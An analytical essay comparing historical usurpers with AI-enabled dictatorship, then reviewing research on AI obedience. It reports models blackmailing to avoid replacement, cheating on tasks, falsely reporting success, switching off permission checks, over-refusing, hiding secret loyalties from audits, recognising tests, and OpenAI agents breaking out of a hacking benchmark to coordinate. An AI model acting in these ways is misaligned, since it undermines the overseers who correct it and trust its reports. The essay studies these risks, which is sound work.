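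The mayor Pippin of Herstal became the strongest man in the kingdom when he defeated his rivals in battle in 687. Yet around 710 the king's court ruled against Pippin's son Grimoald in a dispute over market tolls, so the king was not yet a mere figurehead. When a king died in 737, another of Pippin's sons, Charles Martel, left the throne empty. Charles's own sons made Childeric III king in 743, probably because they needed his name to quieten their opponents. In 751 one of these sons, Pippin the Short, obtained the pope's approval, sent Childeric to a monastery and took the crown. Much of the evidence that the last kings were helpless comes from writers who served Pippin's family and had a reason to exaggerate.

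Japan's emperors lost their power but kept their throne. In the 1180s the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war and got the court's permission to appoint military governors and land stewards in the provinces. In 1192 the court made him shogun, or commander-in-chief. His government, based in Kamakura, hundreds of kilometres from the court in Kyoto, controlled most of the country's warriors. Its men also collected revenue from many estates, and the court had few ways to check what they were doing.

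In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on the country's warriors to overthrow the government in Kamakura, but most fought for Kamakura instead. Go-Toba lost within weeks, and the victors exiled him and chose a new emperor. The war made it clear that Kamakura held power over the imperial court. Within the Kamakura government, regents from the Hōjō family had begun to rule in place of the shogun, and they went on to appoint children as shoguns.

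A figurehead can still be dangerous to those who rule in his place. The emperor Go-Daigo helped destroy the Kamakura government in 1333 and then ruled in person for about three years. In 1868 rebels from western Japan ended the last shogunate in the name of a fifteen-year-old emperor.

The servants generally kept their ruler only as long as they needed his title. The Praetorians could replace one emperor with another. The Frankish mayors needed a king until the pope gave them another source of legitimacy. The shoguns had no claim to a throne reserved for the supposed descendants of a goddess, and their own rule was lawful because the emperor appointed them. An AI that took power might also keep a human in office, because most people would not accept a machine as their rightful ruler.

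### Slave soldiers and the length of reigns

Turanshah's reign of only a few months fits a broader pattern. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns in the two regions were of similar length in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings began to last longer than Muslim sultans.

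Blaydes and Chaney think the difference came from how rulers raised their armies. A European king depended on local lords for soldiers, so the lords could bargain with him to limit his power. A sultan who imported slave soldiers could ignore his local notables, who never became strong enough to restrain him. Blaydes and Chaney found statistical support for a link between limits on kings and more stable rule. They also suggest that reliance on mamluks may explain why England had a Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament gained lasting power over the crown, and Egypt did not.

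A dictator who replaced his coalition with AI would be more like the sultan than the king, and on this evidence he might have a shorter reign. The sultans' methods also seem to have been bad for their subjects, because rulers changed more often and notables still gained no say in how the next one governed.

However, Blaydes and Chaney compared whole regions, which differed in other ways that affect how long a ruler lasts. In Europe the crown increasingly passed to the eldest son, while a sultan often left several sons with comparable claims and good reason to fight. Slave soldiers could also want power for themselves, so the study is a better guide to a ruler who depends on AI of uncertain loyalty than to one whose AI is aligned with him.

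### The English aristocracy and monarchy

An elite can lose power without a coup if the economy changes. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of English aristocrats in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as Duvenaud understands, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He adds that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

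Duvenaud fears the same for humans who nominally own a vast machine economy that they neither run nor understand. They might live in luxury for a long time, until land or energy became scarce and the machines' uses for it looked more valuable than theirs. He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument and accepts that humans might go on collecting a small share of the proceeds forever.

Many landed families did better than he suggests, at least for the first hundred years. English landowners generally owned the coal under their fields. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry his coal to Manchester, and the Marquess of Bute later built docks at Cardiff to export coal from South Wales. The Grosvenor family grew very rich from land in London on which others built houses. The economic historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the richest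 Britons until about 1880.

The British aristocracy's decline began in the 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain and farm rents fell. Heavier inheritance taxes and the First World War then led many families to sell land. Those who had lived entirely off farming suffered most. So Duvenaud is right that new technology eventually made some aristocrats poorer, but others grew richer for generations. The most damaging technology arrived about a century after the first factories.

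Their political decline was more complete. The Reform Act of 1832 gave parliamentary seats to growing industrial towns, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. Even this decline was slow, and as late as 1902 the prime minister was a marquess who sat in the Lords.

The monarchy is a weaker example, because its decline came mostly before industrialisation. Parliament fought Charles I, had him beheaded in 1649, and replaced James II in 1689. No monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708, decades before the first cotton mills. Industrialisation may have helped with the last stage of the decline. In 1834 William IV dismissed his prime minister, Lord Melbourne, and appointed Robert Peel. Peel failed to win a majority in the next election, and Melbourne was back within five months. No monarch has dismissed a prime minister since.

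The aristocrats who adapted had three advantages: they owned things that industry needed, had several generations to adjust, and dominated the Parliament that made the property laws. A human elite that owned power stations and data centres might have the first advantage. But if AI compressed a century of change into a decade, few families or officials would have time to adjust. And if AI also ran the courts and police, it would decide whether to respect the owners' rights.

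### How far the comparison goes

I chose the Praetorians, the mamluks, the mayors and the shoguns because they won.

Far more guards, ministers and generals served until they retired or died, so nobody can calculate from these four cases how often servants take over.

Some rulers also defeated servants of this kind. The Ottoman janissaries began as the sultans' slave soldiers, but by the eighteenth century they had become a hereditary interest group that deposed sultans. Selim III began to train a modern army that could have replaced them. In 1807 the janissaries and their allies overthrew him, and he was killed the following year. His cousin Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, first spent years promoting loyal officers, winning over religious leaders and strengthening the artillery. When he announced a new force in 1826, the janissaries mutinied, and his gunners bombarded their barracks.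 Thousands died, and Mahmud ruled until his death in 1839.

The two sultans' experience supports the theory that a ruler is in most danger just before his replacement army is ready. It also shows that he can survive this period by hiding his intentions and keeping another armed force on his side. A dictator who wanted to replace his generals with AI could learn from Mahmud. To replace the AI later, he would need a second force that the AI neither controlled nor supplied.

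Human usurpers also had weaknesses that an AI might lack. They needed followers, who could change their minds, as the Praetorians did when they abandoned Sejanus once his replacement promised them a reward. Copies of an AI might need no persuading. Usurpers also wanted things that a ruler could offer, such as the money Claudius used to buy the guard's support, but a dictator may have nothing that a misaligned AI wants. Finally, usurpers died, so a long plan depended on their heirs. Pippin's family took 64 years and three generations to get from victory in battle to the crown, and any of its heirs could have been incompetent, whereas an AI could pursue the same plan throughout.

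Other differences favour the ruler. A dictator can test an AI with staged coups, though this works only if the AI doesn't recognise them as staged. Al-Salih could not rehearse his own death to see what his mamluks would do to his son. A dictator could also examine the model's internals, which no king could do with a mayor of the palace.

Above all, an AI may have no ambition. The guardsmen, mamluks, mayors and shoguns all wanted wealth, safety or power for themselves and their families, and without such motives they would have had little reason to turn on their rulers. The decline of the English aristocracy is a closer parallel for an AI without ambition, because the mill owners and American farmers who undermined the aristocracy were mostly trying to sell cloth and grain.

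## Experiments: whom AI models obey

Researchers can give an AI model the same order hundreds of times, change one detail and count how often it complies, whereas historians can only infer why a palace guard obeyed one emperor and killed the next. Most of these experiments involve chatbots and small sums of money, but they bear on an assumption behind much of the theory, that machines will obey orders that soldiers and officials might refuse.

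### Would AI carry out orders that people refuse?

The most direct comparison of people and machines comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which studied cheating for a few cents. People observed ten die rolls in private and reported the results. Reporting a one earned one cent and reporting a six earned six cents, so people could make more money by lying. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to report for them. The agents were 975 other people and four AI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

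When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent. Human agents often reported the true rolls, even though this cost them money. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task in which earnings were taxed and the tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 60 per cent of them in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

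Some ways of using a machine also made people more willing to cheat. In a separate experiment with 597 people, some reported their own rolls, while others gave the job to a machine and controlled it in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
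| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think a vague goal lets people profit from dishonesty without asking for it. A ruler could likewise tell an AI to minimize unrest and never ask how it did so. But when people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people in the die-roll task, and only slightly more often in the tax task. The big difference was in how the machines and people responded to those instructions.

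Warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to each person's instructions, worked best. General reminders about fairness did less. This is discouraging for anyone drafting rules for a government's AI, because nobody can list every abuse in advance and a dictator would write the instructions himself.

The experiment may overstate how often people disobey. The human agents had no superior supervising them and lost only a little money by refusing. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants gave another person what they believed was the strongest available electric shock because an experimenter told them to continue. Soldiers who face a court martial may obey more often than Köbis's volunteers did, in which case a dictator would gain less by replacing them with AI.

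The four models are also old now, and some newer ones refuse openly political abuses. Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as identifying protest organisers or hiding safety problems from inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. Resistance generally fell when the requests were less direct, and in the hardest version all five models complied almost every time.

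Hall used AI models to grade the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judgements or submitted the work for peer review. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes second-hand a July 2026 leaderboard of 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. The test is made up of authoritarian requests, so it can't establish the blog's conclusion that Fable 5 is too cautious to be useful.

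Higher scores are also becoming harder to interpret. Hall reported in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic now uses his scenarios both to train Claude and to evaluate it. A model trained on a test's scenarios may score higher without becoming much more reliable elsewhere, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance.

Most requests for help with gaining power are much less sinister than Hall's. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, on 576 such requests, none of which mentioned illegal or harmful methods. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else, for example by winning a promotion that displaces one's boss.

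The models refused more often when more people stood to lose power. They refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society. They still helped with more than half of the latter, though this category would also include helping someone to win an election lawfully. Refusal rates on all power-shifting requests ranged from 1 to 35 per cent, depending on the model. A plotter who can choose between models should therefore care more about the most compliant one than the average. Martorell and colleagues found no clear difference in refusal rates between American and Chinese models, and no sign that models took their developer's side when the user and the target came from rival countries.

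### Refusals that help a ruler

A model that refuses too much can be useful to a dictator if it refuses his opponents. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models routinely decline to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In their newsletter, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), they compare this with Hall's result and report that models in a follow-up study they had not yet released were reluctant to help people evade the kinds of authoritarian action that Hall had persuaded models to assist. If both findings hold up, the same model might help the secret police build a register of dissidents but refuse to help a dissident stay off it.

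Other tests have found a similar pattern with political speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in July 2026. It asked ten commercial models to write material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive governments and 34 per cent about countries with restrictive ones. The researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address to models that ran mostly in the United States, so the restrictive governments had no direct control over the service.

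Chinese models' refusals follow the interests of the state more closely. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in where the activity took place. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse if the setting was China than if it was a foreign or fictional country. They refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise the government, even when the request was for a peaceful rally supporting the government.

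This fits selectorate theory, since a ruler who fears revolt has the most to lose from people's ability to organise. It also fits older research on Chinese censors, who often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. But the models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism that posed little risk of collective action. Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused these refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design.

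This evidence does not show that current models are firmly authoritarian. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. All of them agreed with a substantial number of authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires, but their responses to realistic tasks were much less authoritarian. Models from authoritarian countries were no more authoritarian than the others. Yet instructions to take an authoritarian view made 15 of the 17 more authoritarian. Who can write a model's instructions may therefore matter more than its default opinions.

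### Would AI act against the person it serves?

An AI is useful to a ruler only if it keeps obeying him when his orders conflict with its goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested this by putting 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model was given a goal and then read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

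*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages reporting that models from every major provider in the study were willing to do at least some harm of this kind, and that they did so after deliberate reasoning, not out of confusion. Some models misbehaved even without a threat of replacement, when their goal merely conflicted with the company's new strategy. A ruler who had told an AI to make his country dominant might meet similar resistance if he later decided to make peace.

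The percentages don't measure how often this would happen in practice. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and the study couldn't establish how often models would face such a situation. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory. The study did establish that models could turn on the people they worked for without anyone training them to do so.

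Newer models misbehave in more mundane ways. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. A minister who read such a model's reports of success would be misinformed, even though the model cheated to pass the task and not to oppose its user.

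The most detailed recent results come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, known as system cards. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, described a small overall decline in alignment compared with Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperates somewhat more readily with people who want to misuse it, and it more readily accepts claims of authority that it can't verify. The second weakness could be more dangerous for a ruler, because the army's AI might accept the word of a general who falsely claimed to speak for him.

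Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company. In rare cases the model got around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases it started other AI agents with their permission checks switched off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. The model seemed to be pursuing the user's task rather than an aim of its own, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception.

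A government might still find that rate uncomfortable. If its AI agents made a million important decisions a day, 0.01 per cent would be 100 cases a day. The ruler could probably tolerate them if all were overeager attempts to finish a job, but if one had a different cause, inspectors would have trouble telling it from the other 99. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, mainly because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

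In a large AI bureaucracy, most orders would pass from one machine to another. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a test in which a manager AI deals with a subordinate model that refuses a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely claimed success. Models from every other developer in the test threatened it, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that it had finished the work. The set-up also made models more likely to suspect they were being tested, so they may have been playing the part of a bad boss.

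A misaligned AI that wanted to take over a state would probably need help from other AI systems, and the evidence on this is slightly reassuring for the ruler. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, the models' odds of refusing roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. The effect seemed larger in more capable models. However, a misaligned AI could claim to be human, and models that share a hidden aim might not need to ask each other for help.

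### Can a disloyal model be found and repaired?

A ruler who suspects that someone has tampered with his AI will want to know whether tests can reveal it. The early evidence was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared and then do something harmful. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models, and one method seemed to teach the models to conceal it better. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, they showed that such a flaw could persist, but not that it would arise by accident.

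Those models had a hidden habit but were not loyal to anyone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closer to the kind of secret loyalty that could help someone stage a coup. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise, the models behaved as ordinary assistants.

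They then audited the models as a customer would have to, by questioning them from the outside. Auditors who didn't know which politician to look for could hardly tell the disloyal models from normal ones. Detection improved when auditors knew the name, but it was still low overall. Inspecting the training data worked much better and picked out the doctored examples even when they were rare. In the most diluted version, where about one example in 32 was doctored, the models still became loyal to the politician, and the inspection was less precise.

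Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that his model is disloyal. If an outside audit catches one disloyal model in five, a clean result lowers his estimate only to about 4 per cent. If an inspection of the training data catches nine in ten, a clean result lowers it to about half a per cent. But a ruler who buys a foreign model probably won't get to see the data, and if his own engineers built the model, he may see only the data they choose to show him. Lamerton and Roger worked with small models and a crude form of loyalty, and it is unclear whether better AI would help concealment or detection more.

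Repairing a known fault looks more promising. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, used AI systems to correct ten alignment failures in another model, including deception and flattering users. For each failure, the systems proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced every failure. The improvement carried over to a test that the systems had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

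Twenty-eight experienced human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the AI human ideas to start from didn't help. The researchers had only one attempt to propose a method, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is better at research, but it suggests that a regime with few alignment specialists could use AI to do some of their work.

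Public tests already measured all ten failures, which isn't true of a secret loyalty. An automated researcher can train away flattery because it can count how often a model flatters people, but it can't do the same for loyalty to an unknown general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. The research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither the humans nor the machines notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work, and the people in charge would then trust a system they had failed to align.

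### Could AI sway a ruler or a public?

Harari's prediction that an AI would manipulate a dictator assumes that the AI would be good at persuasion, and AI is already persuasive in ordinary text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) compared AI with laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

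AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus. Its main advantage seems to have been its ability to produce a lot of information quickly. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

Earlier studies suggest the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments in which the number of facts in an answer mattered more to persuasion than whether the AI had tailored it to the person, though one study did find a significant benefit from tailoring. If facts matter most, an AI trying to persuade a paranoid ruler would need to know more than anyone else at court, rather than have special insight into his personality. It would have that advantage if all his reports passed through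 it. The ruler could protect himself by insisting on short briefings and giving his human ministers time to reply, but he would lose much of the speed he bought the system for.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public who had no military power and little reason to be suspicious. A dictator has spent years with people who want to mislead him, which might make him harder to persuade. He would also talk to the same AI every day for years, and no experiment has measured how that affects a person's judgement.

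A ruler could use AI models to persuade his subjects or foreigners, if the models complied. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using claims from more than 2,100 real influence operations with links to authoritarian states. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. A few softened the propaganda, and others invented details that made it worse.

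Such tests measure whether a model will write propaganda, but propaganda doesn't always work. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1, without its safeguards, could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called this inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models.

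### Models that recognise a test

An experiment on loyalty is informative only if the subject behaves as it would in real use, and AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't mention this, according to an Anthropic document that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of cases when it had stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it had stated that it was in a test. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is. It could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model responds to an obviously contrived story by acting as the villain.

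Researchers try to get around this by reading a model's written reasoning, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that some reasoning never appears in the text. It also criticises Anthropic for relying largely on evaluators from the same family of models, which may share the assumptions of the model they are judging. A ruler with a hundred identical commanders could face the same problem on a larger scale, because they could all fail in the same way. The paper concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

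A bigger problem is that nobody has tested a superintelligence. Current models may behave well partly because they couldn't get away with betraying their users, and this reason would disappear as they improved. Mythos 5.1 is already among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Greater ability could also make a model better at understanding what its user wants, so more capable models wouldn't necessarily misbehave more. But a low rate of misbehaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of how a system that could defeat its owner would behave.

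A government might also use a different model from the one researchers tested. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic's published constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Yet Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Hall accepts that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. Refusal rates for public models are therefore better evidence of what ordinary users could do than of what the people most likely to stage a coup could do.

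Finally, no experiment has put real political power at stake. Köbis's participants stood to gain a few cents, the blackmailed executive was fictional, and *PowerBench* gave the models only a paragraph of text about the societies they were helping to disempower. Researchers can make the scenarios more realistic, but they can't safely test whether an AI would still obey a ruler once it could overthrow him, because they would first have to give it that ability.

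## Observation: governments that use AI and AI agents that disobeyed

Police forces and armies already use AI on real people, and in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without being told to. Much of what outsiders know about such cases comes from the organisations involved, which have reputations to protect.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then works. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government procurement contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least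 30 million people.

Local police bought more after unrest. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, its purchases rose the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Unrest and purchases could have had a common cause, such as a fast-changing local economy, so the economists repeated the estimate using only the unrest they could attribute to the weather. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

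It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. So Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest different prefectures had in weather that usually brings it. If a prefecture's stock of police AI was one standard deviation above average, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. If it had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was half or more. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so good local administration probably doesn't explain the result. The evidence for the one-quarter reduction is only moderately strong, because two of the four estimates are statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

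The economists don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also measured only protection against protests, and insiders have overthrown far more dictators than crowds have. Facial recognition can't detect disloyalty in an interior minister. But protests often frighten a ruler's colleagues into removing him, as happened to Honecker. If police can stop a protest early, the ruler never has to find out whether the army would fire on it. Facial recognition may therefore make coups a little less likely too, though nobody has tested this.

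AI may also be starting to replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But patrol officers are not part of the ruling coalition, and the regime still needs people to make arrests, so dictators are far from being able to rule without generals.

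The firms that sold the systems gained as well. Two years after its first security contract following unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a 49 per cent increase. Many were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, which could put the same tools in the hands of other governments. But they gained no obvious power over the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues point out that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are at its mercy, and give the example of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who by their account spent months in detention after angering the Party.

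### Six systems in six countries

Democracies buy similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six AI systems came into use and who supervised them, using audits, procurement notices, journalists' investigations and other public sources.

| System | Where it operates | What it does | Who runs it | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads vehicle number plates | A private company and its customers, including police | Expanding |
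| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | 13 police forces | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | The city government | Scrapped after bias audits |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended people as military targets | The Israeli army | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines data on residents, especially Uyghurs | Regional police | Expanding |
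| Sfera | Moscow metro | Takes fares by recognising faces | Public and private partners | Expanding |

The researchers expected the systems to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same features in both. Police used data that people had given the state for other purposes, and staff ignored the checks meant to restrain them.

Moscow is the clearest case of AI helping a ruler against his opponents. The city introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, to make paying fares easier. By 2022, police had used it to find and detain 141 residents for protesting. Past protesters also reported preemptive arrests before major holidays.

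Mass detention in Xinjiang seems to depend less on advanced AI than one might expect. Cameras and software gather enormous amounts of information about Uyghurs, but investigators found that detentions were based on simple rules written by officials. This suggests that a government can lock up a large part of a minority without anything close to superintelligence.

In other cases, the people who operate the system have gained discretion. British police officers largely decide for themselves when using the vans is proportionate. American police who search Flock Safety's records must give a reason, but many enter one too vague for an auditor to check. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get around state laws. The company can't detect when users abuse the system. No president or governor planned this network as a whole, and Sania and colleagues argue that its fragmentation makes it harder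 to regulate or dismantle.

Lavender shows that a human veto may be a weak check on an AI system. The Israeli army says that analysts check whether each recommended target meets the requirements of international law. Journalists reported that analysts under pressure to meet performance standards spent about 20 seconds on each, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, one analyst could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift, and about 144 of them would be wrong at the system's reported error rate of 10 per cent. The system's choice almost always stood. Yet the army set the pace and could have stopped using Lavender at any time, so it had delegated decisions about individuals without losing control of the war.

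On this evidence, AI has mostly strengthened whoever already commanded the police or the army. It has also given some officials and firms more room to act without supervision, but in none of the six cases did any of them use that freedom to overthrow a government. Six cases are too few to show how common any of this is, especially as the researchers chose systems with enough public information in English. They also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later work. Those restraints matter, because the only system a government formally scrapped was in Amsterdam, where developers found during testing that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often, and officials acted on the audits.

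### Anthropic and the Department of War

A government that rents AI from a company may have to accept the company's conditions. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to 200 million dollars with the Pentagon. The company was willing to support most military work, but not mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

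Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said the department had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to drop its conditions. The department replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that a contractor could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carried out.

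The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

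Two groups of people disagreed about what the military could order Claude to do, and Claude itself took no part in the dispute. The department couldn't negotiate Anthropic into accepting its terms, but it could look for another supplier, so the company's veto would last only until it was replaced. Six months could be a long time during a war, so a supplier has some leverage, and it would have much more if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits. Judges could also overrule both sides, at least for a time. Power dispersed in this way depends on institutions that a dictatorship lacks. A company in Moscow could hardly publish a refusal and then take the president to court. Forethought's proposal that developers train military AI to refuse illegitimate orders has the same difficulty, because the customer has to agree to buy such an AI.

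### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included an AI "minister" called Diella. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The state's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts and make them free of corruption.

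Rama delegated this work to Diella, which has the title of minister, but people kept the power. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he could change its duties or abolish the post. The agency's engineers could also alter the system.

The software also can't prevent corruption by the people who control its instructions and data. In December 2025 prosecutors accused the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, of rigging tenders. If Diella ever awards large contracts, the test will be whether its choice stands when the prime minister or the agency doesn't want the winning bidder. If they can quietly rerun the tender until a different company wins, they are still in charge.

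### The Hugging Face incident

In all these cases the AI did more or less what its operators wanted, but in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI did not. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

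Two accounts describe what happened next: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let these three researchers into its offices for six days, and they studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

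The tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of the unsolved tasks left a message in an internal service that agents used to install software. Other agents found it, and about 1,200 eventually used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

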